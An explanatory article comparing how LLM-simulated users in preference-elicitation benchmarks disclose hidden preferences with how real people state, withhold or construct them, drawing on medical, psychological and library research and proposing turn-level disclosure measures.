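# How LLM-simulated users disclose hidden preferences compared with real people

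## Hidden preferences, simulated users and elicitation scores

AI assistants built on large language models can now shop, book travel and write software for their users. People who ask for such help seldom list everything that matters to them, so part of an assistant's job is preference elicitation, which means finding out what the user wants, usually by asking. Researchers have built many tests of how assistants deal with users. In the design that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes as dominant, a second language model plays the user instead of a person.

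That second model is the simulated user. In an elicitation test, its instructions include hidden preferences, which are requirements the assistant cannot see. The assistant's elicitation score is the share of these preferences that it finds out, or satisfies in its final result. A simulated user discloses a preference when it states or clearly implies it in one of its turns, and volunteers the preference if the assistant had not asked about it.

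### One test from start to finish

*ACCORD* (2026), a collection of shopping and travel tests, includes a scenario about buying protein powder. It begins with an instruction card, which describes the person the language model should play. This person has recently moved to a plant-based diet because of lactose intolerance and gluten sensitivity, and wants a protein supplement for morning smoothies. The four entries needed to follow the test are a budget of $45, a dietary need (no dairy, no gluten), strawberry flavour, and a pack of 19 servings. The card also includes a wish to avoid genetically modified ingredients and some notes on flexibility, such as accepting vanilla if strawberry is unavailable.

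The assistant has no access to this information. It receives only an opening request, which might just ask for a protein powder that goes well in smoothies. It can then search a simulated online shop with about 1.2 million products or message the user. It is limited to 50 steps in the shop and 20 turns of conversation.

When the assistant asks how much the shopper wants to spend, the question matches an entry on the card, and the simulated user replies that $45 is the limit. Questions about diet and flavour work the same way. The card marks the pack size entry "only reveal if value mentioned", so the simulated user answers a general question about size evasively and reveals the preference only when the assistant names the 19-serving pack. A disclosure rule is an instruction or program that fixes when a simulated user may reveal a preference, and this card uses two of them.

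Other tests use different rules for disclosure, so the same question can get different results. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) gives every hidden item trigger keywords. The simulated user reveals an item when the assistant's question matches its keywords in meaning. Otherwise it gives a stock reply, and it never volunteers anything. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) restricts the simulated user to the text of its preferences. It answers a matching question with the matching preference, and responds to any other question by asking the assistant to proceed with its best judgement. When the assistant offers a solution, the simulated user also states every preference that the solution violates. An assistant could therefore skip the questions, offer our shopper a chocolate whey powder at $60, and learn the budget, diet and flavour from the correction.

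The test ends when the assistant buys something or runs out of steps. In the shopping half of *ACCORD*, another language model then compares the purchase with each entry on the card, because plain text matching would reject "x-large" where the card has "XL". A $40 strawberry powder that is free of dairy and gluten but comes in the wrong pack size satisfies three of our four entries and scores 0.75. This ignores the partial credit that the real scoring gives for flexible preferences.

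*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter score. In its tests of personal advice and text summaries, the judge is again a language model, which checks the assistant's output after each exchange. A conversation succeeds only if a single output satisfies all the hidden preferences within ten turns. Three other models then checked the judge and, by majority vote, rated it as having followed its instructions in 74% of conversations. Some of the error in such a score therefore comes from the judge rather than from the assistant or the user.

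Another weakness of scoring the result is that an assistant can satisfy a preference it never discovered, because many products happen to fit. In the shopping half of *ACCORD*, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, sent the user no messages in at least half of the runs it completed with the standard prompt. Its purchases still scored 0.71 on firm preferences that the opening request had left out. Lucky guesses, typical products and a lenient judge could each explain part of that score, but questions to the user cannot explain much of it. The travel half makes some lucky guesses harder by adding decoys that fit everything except one hidden fallback.

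Counting only what the assistant found out in conversation would remove the luck, but it would also ignore what the assistant does with that information. An assistant may ask good questions and then buy the wrong thing. In the advice task of Tsaknakis and colleagues, the assistant's most frequent errors were to uncover a preference and later neglect it or apply it only in part.

### Why a language model plays the user

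Tests with people are slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 participants to obtain three conversations for each of 165 customer-service tasks. They also used 31 language models as simulated users on the same tasks, which requires no recruitment and produces more than 5,000 conversations even if each model does each task only once. *T1-Bench* (2026), another customer-service test, also describes running without human intervention as an advantage.

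Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat. After changing the assistant, a developer can run it again with the same card and the same model, whereas a person who has already had the protein-powder conversation would bring that experience to a second one. The repetition is only approximate, though. According to *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, a simulated user that consists of a single prompted model is hard to control and reproduce, and tends to disclose more than the situation requires.

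A planted preference also gives researchers a known right answer. *ACCORD* first picks a product from the shop and then writes the card from that product's features, so researchers know what a good purchase would be before the conversation starts. They would have to ask a real shopper afterwards, and the conversation may have changed the answer.

The earliest simulated users, from 1997, chose each action from the system's last action alone and so had no coherent goal (*Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, 2024). In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave the simulated user a hidden goal and an agenda, which was a stack of things still to say, and the user took the top few items at each turn (*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*). These simulators behaved consistently, but developers had to write their rules by hand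 and could not reuse them in a new domain (*In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, 2023). A language model needs only a new card describing the user in ordinary English.

### Four reasons why a preference stays unspoken

The card does not distinguish between entries that the assistant has not yet heard. Real people leave things unsaid for different reasons, and an assistant has to handle those reasons differently.

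Often a preference is hidden because nobody has asked about it. For example, a shopper knows that they want strawberry and will readily say so once flavour comes up.

Users may also leave out a preference because they think it is obvious. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, which is about how software engineers learn what customers need, treat such omissions as a normal part of communication. People leave out what they take to be common ground, which saves effort as long as the other side shares it. For example, a shopper who has mentioned a plant-based diet may think that already rules out whey, a milk product, and may well answer no when asked whether there is anything else to consider.

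People sometimes withhold information deliberately. *Unknown knowns: tacit knowledge in requirements engineering* (2011) lists perceived personal advantage as one reason a customer might keep knowledge from an analyst. Our shopper might suspect that an assistant that knows the spending limit will spend up to it, and could then answer a direct question about budget vaguely or give a lower figure, such as $30.

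Finally, the user may not have formed the preference. Someone who has never bought protein powder has probably not thought about the number of servings, and so has no preference to report when asked about pack size. They may form one when they see a small tub next to a three-month supply. Here, an unformed preference is one that the user does not yet have or does not recognise. *Unknown knowns* lists the second case, knowledge that people do not realise they hold, separately from knowledge that they try to share but cannot put into words.

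An instruction card almost perfectly represents a preference that a person hasn't mentioned only because nobody asked. The card lists a definite preference, and the instruction to share it when asked matches what a willing person does. Preferences that seem too obvious to mention are harder to represent. A person leaves these out because they believe the assistant already understands them, but an entry that only reads "dairy-free" doesn't record that belief. The simulated user therefore treats it like any other preference that nobody has asked about yet.

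It is easy to instruct a simulated user to withhold a preference, but a real person has a motive for withholding and may relent for a reason, such as the assistant explaining why it needs the figure. Whoever writes the card has to script both the motive and the reason. The fallbacks in *ACCORD* come close to this, since the simulated shopper doesn't mention vanilla until the assistant reports that strawberry is unavailable, much as a negotiator holds back a second-best offer.

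Planting works least well for unformed preferences. The author must write down a value that the person is supposed not to have, so the language model has that value in its instructions from the first turn. The 19-serving entry contains a triggered preference, which the simulated user discloses only after the assistant mentions a particular option or feature. This imitates the moment of disclosure but not the process of forming a preference. A person who sees a 19-serving tub might want it, want a larger one, or turn out not to care. Someone asked how often they make smoothies might work out a size without seeing any tub. Only one size is right on the card, and *ACCORD* states that direct questions cannot elicit preferences of this kind.

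When a question matches none of its hidden preferences, the simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* picks a reply at random from a pool that includes "I haven't decided yet", "no particular preference" and "you decide for me". A real person who said "I haven't decided yet" would be undecided, and a good assistant would show them some options. "No particular preference" would mean the person was indifferent, and "you decide for me" would mean they were delegating the choice. Because the simulated user picks among these replies at random, its "I haven't decided yet" doesn't indicate an unformed preference.

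### Skill and readiness to talk

How much of an assistant's high score on such a test comes from its own skill, and how much from the simulated user's readiness to disclose its preferences?

Tsaknakis and colleagues include conversations in which a simulated traveller asks different assistants for restaurants in Mumbai. The traveller has one hidden preference, which is to avoid spicy food. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, asks about cuisine, formal or casual dining, and then dietary restrictions, and uncovers the preference with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, asks about cuisine, regions of India, the dishes of one region, and then festivals, and needs five questions to uncover it. This is only one example, and both models are now dated, but the traveller's profile and disclosure rule were the same in both conversations, and the order of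 the questions accounts for the delay.

The same researchers also varied the simulated user while keeping the assistant the same. Their usual user is passive and only answers questions. In a variant of the summary task, an active user could instead comment on a draft and ask for changes. On patent documents, with three hidden preferences about the summary, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 64% of cases with the passive user and in all of them with the active one. But the assistant also showed the active user a draft at every turn, which gave the user something to correct, so the rise does not reflect the user's talkativeness alone.

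In older agenda-based simulators, the user's readiness to talk was an explicit number, the count of items the user took off the stack in one turn. Schatzmann and colleagues recommended learning it from recorded dialogues, or choosing mostly small values where there were none. A prompted language model has no such setting. How much it discloses depends on the wording of the card, the disclosure rule and tendencies from its training, so a developer who swaps models may unintentionally change the difficulty of the test.

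Concern about the gap between simulated and real users also predates the current tests. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) called it the major limitation of using simulators to train dialogue systems. Schatzmann and colleagues had addressed it by testing their trained system with 40 people, who received a correct recommendation in 145 of 160 conversations. Few developers of present-day assistants would learn as much from a simulator alone as from a test with people. Using the same assistant, Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Those simulated users also differed from the participants in politeness and in their reactions to mistakes, so disclosure may not explain the whole 14-point difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a good result in simulation shows the assistant can handle that simulator's choices about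 when to share information, but doesn't show whether it can handle people's.

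## How real people state, withhold and discover what they want

A simulated user gets an instruction card with a full list of definite preferences and a rule for disclosing them. Real people who need help from a doctor, a librarian or a search tool behave less neatly, and researchers have studied their behaviour for more than fifty years. The participants in these studies did not talk to present-day AI assistants, so the percentages reported do not apply to an assistant's users. The behaviour observed is still a useful guide to what a simulated user would have to imitate.

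### Needs that patients leave unsaid

To measure what people leave out, researchers need a separate record of what those people wanted. For *Patients' unvoiced agendas in general practice consultations*, Barry, Bradley and colleagues (2000) interviewed 35 patients in England before they saw their doctors. They asked the patients what they thought was wrong, what they hoped the doctor would do, and what they did not want the doctor to do. They then recorded each consultation, interviewed the doctor the next day and visited the patient again a week later.

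All 35 patients had more than one item on their agenda (their ideas, concerns and expectations), and most had five or more. Only four voiced every item. Patients usually described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or a prescription. They more often kept quiet about their fears for the future, their own theories of the illness, side effects, and not wanting a prescription. Of the 33 patients who had symptoms to report, nine left at least one out.

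One mother brought in her three-year-old daughter, who had a cough. The mother had nine items on her agenda and voiced three. She did not tell the doctor that she would rather avoid antibiotics. He assumed she had come for them and prescribed the antibiotic amoxicillin. The mother took this to mean that the infection must be serious, and gave her daughter the whole course. In his interview, the doctor said he had realised he need not have prescribed anything.

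*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* requires a simulated user to state every preference that a proposed solution violates. A simulated mother whose listed preferences included "no antibiotics" would have objected as soon as the doctor suggested them, but the real mother did not. Patients may defer to doctors more than shoppers defer to an AI assistant, but a test in which simulated users always correct the assistant's mistakes still assumes that real users would speak up every time.

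Barry and colleagues also showed that consultations can seem more straightforward in a transcript than they were. An earlier study had classed nearly half of its consultations as straightforward, and by the same criteria, 15 of these 35 would have qualified. Once the researchers added what patients had said in the interviews, only three did. Estimates of hidden needs based on recorded conversations alone will probably be too low.

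The figure of four in 35 is not an estimate for patients in general, because the researchers looked for consultations in which a prescribing decision was likely and picked the 35 cases from 62 to cover a range of patients and all 20 doctors. They did not ask patients why they had kept quiet, and they accept that a concern can seem less important as a consultation goes on. The interview may also have added to patients' agendas, because someone asked what they don't want the doctor to do may form a view on the spot.

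In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) studied why people withhold information from clinicians. They ran two online surveys of American adults in 2015. One had 2,011 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with an average age of 36. The other had 2,499 participants aged 50 and over. The researchers asked both groups whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things, such as having a poor diet or not taking medicine as instructed.

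In the Mechanical Turk sample, 81.1% had done so at least once, as had 61.4% of the older sample. People in both samples most often withheld that they disagreed with the clinician's recommendation (45.7% and 31.4%), so the mother's silence about antibiotics was not unusual. Participants then chose their reasons from a list and could select several. Some of the reasons are below, with the percentage of withheld items for which participants selected each.

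| Reason for not telling the clinician | Mechanical Turk | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to be judged or lectured | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% |
| Did not want to take up more of the clinician's time | 45.2% | 35.9% |
| Did not think it mattered | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Did not want it in the medical record | 34.5% | 30.6% |
| Did not think the clinician could help | 27.7% | 28.9% |

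A direct question would probably bring out something a patient had thought unimportant. It may do little for a patient who fears a lecture, since the question makes a lecture more likely. A card whose only instruction is to wait for a question therefore doesn't represent the patient who stays quiet out of fear.

The 81.1% includes everyone who had ever withheld one of the seven things, even at a single appointment, so it does not measure the share of needs that go unspoken in one conversation. Levy and colleagues add that participants may have under-reported what they withheld, and may have worked out their reasons only afterwards.

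### Preferences that people build while choosing

Both studies assume the patient has something definite to say and may or may not say it. But psychologists who study decisions have found that the answer sometimes depends on how somebody asks. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of this work, including an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas.

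The experimenters offered gamblers pairs of bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. The two have the same average value, as the arithmetic shows:

- safer bet: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips
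- long shot: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips

Each gambler first chose which bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Both tasks measure which bet the person values more, so someone with a settled preference should favor the same bet both times.

Gamblers chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and picked each about equally often. When they named prices, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked for more money for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. It can cost people money, since an experimenter could sell them the long shot at their own high price, let them swap it for the safer bet they prefer, buy that back at their lower price, and start again.

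Slovic explains the reversal by what each question makes people think about. People choosing between bets attend mostly to the chance of winning. People naming a price start from the amount they could win, which is already in money, and adjust it down too little. He and his colleagues tested this by replacing the cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, which is consistent with the match between cash prizes and dollar prices causing part of the effect.

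In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit preference reversals by using better incentives and tighter controls, but they still found them. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. So people can acquire stable preferences, given practice and feedback.

Simon and colleagues (2008) describe a wider literature in which people are often unsure of their preferences, hold inconsistent ones, and change them while deciding. They note that several researchers have said preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology, meaning that people construct them more than they uncover them. When a simulated user's preferences are planted on a card, they exist from the start and the assistant only has to uncover them, as in archaeology.

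How far this applies to an ordinary purchase depends on the preference. The casino bets were unfamiliar and had equal average values, so the way the question was asked could easily change the answer. Our protein-powder shopper's gluten sensitivity does not depend on how an assistant asks about it, but their views on price against pack size might. An assistant that asks "which of these two tubs would you rather have?" could get a different ranking from one that asks "how much would you pay for each?", even if both record the answers correctly. A scorer that compares the purchase with one fixed entry would still mark one of them wrong.

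### Preferences that people recognise when they see the options

Someone who does not know what is available may have no reason to think about a feature until they see it vary. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) gives the example of a person who asks for a cheap laptop with long battery life. The best matches may all be standard models with a 14-inch screen and a weight of about 3 kilograms. If the person sees nothing lighter, they may never say that weight matters.

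In example-critiquing, a search tool shows some options, the user comments on them, and the tool adds each comment to its record of the user's preferences before showing the next set. Viappiani and colleagues built such a tool for student housing, where flats differed in ten features, including rent, furniture and distance to the university. One version showed the six best matches. The other showed the three best matches and three suggestions, flats that could become the best choice if the user had a preference they had not yet stated.

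They first put both versions on a public website and collected logs from 63 active users. People began by stating just over two preferences in either version. Those who saw only the best matches added 0.64 on average, and those who also saw suggestions added 1.46. Both groups went through about three rounds, so the difference was not simply due to longer use.

In a second study, 40 students used both versions under supervision, half starting with each. At the end they looked through all 100 flats and named the one they preferred. After the first search, 45% of those without suggestions had found that flat, against 72% of those with them. When the groups swapped versions, the group that gained suggestions rose to 80% and the group that lost them fell to 67%, so a second attempt alone does not explain the improvement. The groups were small, but suggestions helped in both comparisons.

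If a student first mentioned wanting a furnished room after seeing an example, the logs can't show whether they had wanted one all along or decided when they saw the furniture. The higher accuracy suggests that many of the added preferences mattered to the students, who stood by the resulting choices after seeing every alternative. Looking through 100 flats could also have influenced what they finally said they preferred.

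Viappiani and colleagues also describe how a direct question can draw a misleading answer. Suppose a student wants an unfurnished place and does not care whether it is a room, a studio or a flat. When the tool asks which type she prefers, she answers "a flat" because she knows that flats are the most likely to be unfurnished. The tool then ranks flats above a cheap, unfurnished studio five minutes from the university, which she would have liked best. The example is hypothetical, but it suggests a behaviour that a card leaves out. When a question matches no entry, the simulated users described earlier give a stock reply or leave the decision to the assistant, whereas a person may give a misleading answer that sounds like a preference.

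### Needs that people cannot yet put into words

Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) drew on taped interviews with librarians and information specialists who handled technical inquiries. They told him that people seldom ask at first for what they want. One visitor asked whether a certain place existed but needed information on rat repellents. Another asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but was preparing a broad company proposal on commercial aviation.

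Taylor explains such requests by dividing the development of a question into four levels. First, the person has a vague dissatisfaction that they may be unable to express. They then form a rough idea of the problem, which they would describe in a rambling way. Next, they can state the question clearly. Finally, they recast it to fit what they think the library can deliver. Taylor calls this last version the compromised need, and it is usually what the librarian hears first.

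Taylor's visitors left out their purpose and asked for something else instead, so a librarian who fetched exactly what they asked for would have failed them. If users treat an AI assistant the same way, their opening requests may be misleading as well as incomplete. In tests such as *ACCORD*, by contrast, the opening request leaves out some of the card, but what it includes is true.

The librarians therefore asked people about their purpose. According to Taylor, people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. For example, a shopper with no view on pack size can still say that they make a smoothie every morning and hate reordering.

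Taylor's evidence is thin by modern standards. He relied on what librarians remembered, and wrote that quantitative data on these exchanges did not exist. He offered the four levels as convenient points on a continuum. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, went somewhat further. They start from an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which a person facing a problem realises that their knowledge is inadequate but in general cannot specify what they need to resolve it.

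The researchers interviewed 35 people about their problems without asking them to write a search query. They analysed which words each person used close together and drew the results as a network of concepts. They judged intuitively that a conventional search, which returns the text most similar to the request, seemed right for only two of the 35, but they were arguing for a different kind of system. In the interviews, people who could not have specified an answer still gave usable descriptions of their problem.

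### Short answers and shared effort

Even people who know what they want and have no reason to hide it don't normally state all their preferences at once. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. By that standard, "$45" is a complete answer to a question about budget, and a shopper who also listed diet, flavour and pack size would be saying more than the question required. The same expectations let listeners infer what a speaker leaves out. For example, a listener who hears that a shopper eats a plant-based diet can infer that whey is ruled out.

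According to the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, people in conversation try to minimize the total effort both sides spend on understanding each other, a principle they call least collaborative effort. Making a rough request and letting the other person ask about it often takes less effort than composing a perfect one alone. One of the librarians Taylor interviewed recalled a visitor who was interested in "contact terminals". The librarian found the term vague and suggested spring terminals, then soldered ones. The visitor rejected both before it became clear that he meant the wrapped type.

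Something similar happens in a consultation that *Agenda Setting in Outpatient Consultation of Older Adults With Long-COVID* reproduces. The doctor asks whether everything is good, and the patient says she wishes it were. He asks why, and she says only that she isn't comfortable. He guesses that she has had COVID. She confirms this, says it was serious, and only then mentions her lasting symptoms. A simulated user with these symptoms in its instructions would probably have mentioned them when the doctor asked why.

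People also learn from the setting what to leave out. According to *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of research on recorded consultations, an appointment for an acute illness is organised around one main problem, although patients often bring several. A patient who mentions only one problem may be following that format and still have others to raise.

These ideas predict short answers and gradual disclosure in quick conversation. They don't predict how many preferences people state per turn, or imply that every realistic message is short. When replies are slow, as in email, one long message can save both sides effort. A user who expects an AI assistant to work alone for twenty minutes has a similar reason to put a lot into the first request. A developer therefore can't call a long opening unrealistic without knowing how people write in that setting.

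### When people tell a machine more

If fear of judgement keeps patients quiet, they might tell a machine more than they tell a doctor. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested part of this idea in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). An animated interviewer on a screen asked participants about topics such as sleep and mood. The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated, and others that a person in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Independently of what participants were told, a human operator controlled the interviewer in some sessions and software ran it in the rest.

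People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of negative evaluation (averaging 16.5, against 18.6 for the others). They also scored lower on a questionnaire measuring how hard people try to make a good impression. Whether a human was actually in control made no difference to either score. One participant who had heard that people were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

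That remark is the closest this experiment comes to measuring disclosure. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how willing people felt to disclose and had no objective measure of what people disclosed. They recruited 239 people and kept 154, then dropped nine more because the software had failed. The exclusions included participants who did not believe what the researchers had told them about the interviewer, and people that suspicious may also be guarded about themselves.

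Everybody in the conference experiment talked to the same virtual interviewer, and the experiment compared two beliefs about who was listening. Press coverage made the result sound broader. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) describes patients as more willing to disclose to virtual humans than to actual ones. An earlier meta-analysis by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler, summarised by Gratch and colleagues, better supports that general claim. It found that, across many studies, people disclosed more personal information in assessments given by computer than in traditional ones. The difference was largest for information that was illegal, unethical or stigmatised.

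The advantage may not last, and its cause is uncertain. Gratch and colleagues cite work in which patients who met a virtual human repeatedly became more concerned with giving socially desirable answers over time, while patients using a text-based system became less so. Eight years later, *How does a virtual human earn your trust (2022)* still described it as unclear which attributes of a virtual human make people more willing to disclose.

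For AI assistants, the effect should be strongest where shame keeps people from disclosing. A user might tell a chatbot about a drinking habit that they would hide from a doctor. The effect should be weaker for preferences that carry little shame, such as liking strawberry. A shopper who hides their budget for fear that the assistant will spend all of it has no more reason to reveal it to a machine than to a person, because the worry is about whose interests the assistant serves. Developers also can't assume that users feel unobserved, since many will know that companies store their conversations.

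### What makes people disclose more or less

Human disclosure rates vary, even among users of the same tool. People who used the student housing tool on the public website finished with between three and four preferences. In the supervised study, students finished their first search with more than five, whichever version they began with. The features and the way of stating preferences were the same in both studies. The supervised students probably tried harder, because they knew that researchers were watching and had agreed to look for their favourite flat. They were also different people, and many had looked for housing in the area before, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

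Effort matters in the medical surveys too, where participants often said they had not wanted to take up more of the clinician's time. A user talking to an assistant isn't keeping anyone else waiting, but typing takes effort, and a user buying a $40 tub of powder may accept an imperfect choice rather than answer a sixth question.

Levy and colleagues found in both samples that people in worse health were more likely to have withheld something, even though they had more at stake. Part of the reason may be that they see clinicians more often and have had more chances to withhold things. A serious condition also gives a patient more reason to speak, but it may give them more to be ashamed of. A gluten-sensitive shopper has a similar reason to speak and little to be ashamed of, and so will probably mention gluten early.

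Privacy has a more consistent effect. People say more when they think nobody is judging them at that moment. In about a third of the cases in the surveys, they withheld something partly to keep it out of their medical record. An assistant that remembers past conversations might make users hold back in the same way, but no study here tested that.

What people can say about their preferences depends on their expertise. Someone who buys protein powder every month has had the repetition and feedback that removed preference reversals in the market experiments, and can probably state a pack size at once. A first-time buyer may need to see some tubs or describe their morning routine first. Taylor adds that the helper's expertise also matters. Visitors were willing to start with a less polished version of their question if they accepted the librarian as a colleague, and librarians earned that acceptance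 by knowing the subject.

How much people disclose can depend as much on the helper's manner as on anything about themselves. One patient in the study by Barry and colleagues, a 42-year-old lorry driver under severe stress, had a long and complicated agenda and voiced most of it, which the researchers credit to his doctor's patient-centred behaviour. Even so, he never said that he did not want antidepressants, which had made him sluggish in the past. The doctor prescribed sleeping tablets, but the patient mistook them for antidepressants and did not fill the prescription. A simulated user that discloses at a fixed rate would have told a brusque doctor just as much as this one, so an elicitation test using it would miss the difference between doctors that it should detect.

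## Measuring disclosure in conversations with people and simulators

To find out whether a simulated user discloses preferences as people do, a developer has to count disclosures in conversations with simulated users and with people. Totals are not enough, because they combine preferences the user volunteered with those the assistant asked for.

### Labelling each turn

The procedure needs a list of the hidden preferences and a labeller, who can be a person or a language model. For every user turn, the labeller marks each preference as stated, implied or absent. The labeller then reads the assistant's preceding message and marks whether the assistant asked about that preference specifically ("do you avoid gluten?"), asked about the general topic ("how do you usually eat?") or did neither. Only the first disclosure of a preference counts, since later mentions add no new information.

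To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose our protein-powder shopper has five hidden preferences: a $45 budget, no dairy, no gluten, strawberry flavour and a 19-serving pack. The card allows the shopper to reveal the first four when asked, but the pack size only after the assistant names the 19-serving pack. The assistant follows a fixed script of four questions: how the shopper usually eats, how much they want to spend, which flavour they like and how big a tub they want.

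A person playing the shopper opens with "need a protein powder for smoothies". They answer the question about eating with "plant-based these days", which implies no dairy but doesn't mention gluten. They answer the budget question with "under $45" and the flavour question with "strawberry, oh and no gluten". When the assistant asks about tub size, they say "not sure".

A simulated user with the same card opens with "Hi! I'm looking for a strawberry protein powder for my morning smoothies." When asked about its diet, it replies "I eat a plant-based diet, and I need it to be dairy-free and gluten-free." On budget, it says "My budget is up to $45 in total." When asked about flavour, which it has already mentioned, it replies "Strawberry would be wonderful, thank you so much for asking!" Finally, it says "I'd love the pack with 19 servings, please."

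Five measures follow from the labels:

- The share volunteered is the proportion of disclosed preferences that the preceding message did not ask for. The person volunteered gluten, one of four disclosures (25%). The simulated user volunteered strawberry, one of five (20%).
- Preferences per answer is the number of new preferences in the user's replies to questions, divided by the number of replies. Both users disclosed four preferences in four replies, so both average 1.
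- The cumulative share is the percentage of all hidden preferences that the user has disclosed by a given turn. Over the five turns it runs 0, 20, 40, 80, 80 for the person and 20, 60, 80, 80, 100 for the simulated user.
- The premature disclosure rate is the percentage of hidden preferences that the user discloses before the card allows it. The simulated user did this with strawberry and the pack size (40%), and the person never did.
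- The missed disclosure rate is the percentage of opportunities that the user passes up. An opportunity arises when the assistant asks for a preference, specifically or by topic, that the user has not yet disclosed and that the card lets them disclose. The person missed one of four, by leaving out gluten when the assistant asked about eating (25%). The simulated user missed none of three.

The two users volunteer a similar share of their preferences and reveal a similar number per answer, but the simulated user reveals them sooner. After two turns, the assistant knows three of the simulated user's preferences and only one of the person's. If most people behaved like this one, the simulated user would be over-disclosing.

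Volunteering and premature disclosure overlap but are not the same. The simulated user gave its pack size in reply to a question about size, so it did not volunteer the information, but the disclosure was premature because, under the rules on its card, it should have waited until the assistant named the 19-serving pack. The person mentioned gluten after the conversation had moved on to flavour, which counts as volunteering, but this was not premature because they had been free to mention it since the earlier question about eating.

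It also helps to calculate the rate of missed disclosures separately for specific and topic questions. A simulated user that relies on literal matching will miss few preferences when the assistant names them, but many when the assistant asks about a broader topic. A combined rate would hide this difference, especially if the assistant asked mostly specific questions.

### Why word and identifier counts are weak evidence

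Labelling preferences takes time and judgement, so researchers often count something easier. Zhou and colleagues describe a user's "information pattern" with four figures that a program can calculate from the text:

- front-loading, the percentage of all the user's words that fall in the first two user turns
- identifiers per turn, the average number of strings that look like email addresses, order numbers or other codes
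- opening length, the number of words in the first user turn
- words per turn

These counts don't require a list of hidden preferences, so they are practical for comparing dozens of simulators. But they can miss differences in disclosure completely. In the invented example, the person used 9 of their 18 words in the first two turns, and the simulated user used 26 of its 52. Front-loading is 50% for both, even though the simulated user had disclosed three times as many preferences by then. Neither user produced an identifier, because "strawberry" and "gluten-free" don't look like codes. The simulated user's opening was twice as long (12 words against 6), but only one of the extra words disclosed a preference.

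Front-loading also depends on how long the conversation lasts. If all turns were equally long, the first two would contain 67% of the words in a three-turn conversation and 25% in an eight-turn one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a simulated customer returning an air purifier finished in three turns, while a person took eight, partly because an authentication error made the assistant ask again. When the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed only those, in three words. The simulated customer gave them in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number.

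Identifier counts are more useful in customer service than in shopping because an order number is often what the assistant needs. All of these counts are best treated as a reason to read the transcripts when the preferences are about taste, diet or price.

### Turning two figures into a similarity score

To compare a simulator with people on any one measure, Zhou and colleagues use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the simulator's value and H is the human value, the score is

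2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

with 100 meaning that the two values are equal. On 50 of their customer-service tasks, front-loading was 43% for one simulated user and 32% for people, which gives 2 × 32 / (43 + 32) × 100 = 85.3.

The score doesn't show which value was larger. A simulated user with front-loading of 23.8% would also score 85.3 against people at 32%, although it would hold back words that people put at the start. These two simulators could have opposite effects on an elicitation score, so developers should report M and H next to the coefficient.

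Zhou and colleagues set the score to 100 when both values are zero. The two shoppers in the invented example would score 100 on identifiers per turn only because both counts are zero.

The coefficient also compares averages. Suppose half of all people put 10% of their words in the first two turns and the other half put 54%. A simulator that always put 32% there would get a perfect score even though it matched no individual person. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic avoids this by comparing whole distributions. It is the largest gap, across all values, between the share of human conversations and the share of simulated ones at or below a given value. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

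### Keeping the task and the assistant the same

Zhou and colleagues replaced only the user and kept the tasks and assistant the same, because what users disclose depends on what they are asked. If people talk to an assistant that asks about diet and simulated users talk to one that doesn't, the two groups will disclose different amounts for reasons unrelated to the users.

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, explain how labeling users from finished conversations can make a simulator inaccurate. Suppose an assistant recommends two products equally often, and customers buy one 80% of the time it is recommended and the other 20%. A simulator trained on labels from those conversations will simulate a purchase in half of them. If a new assistant always recommends the more popular product, the real purchase rate rises to 80%, but the simulated rate stays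 at 50%. This happens because the label "made a purchase" depends on what the old assistant recommended as well as on the customer.

A label such as "reticent" would have the same problem. A labeller might apply it to a shopper who disclosed one preference in ten turns, even though the assistant had asked only one useful question. Missed disclosure is a safer measure because it counts only the occasions when the assistant asked.

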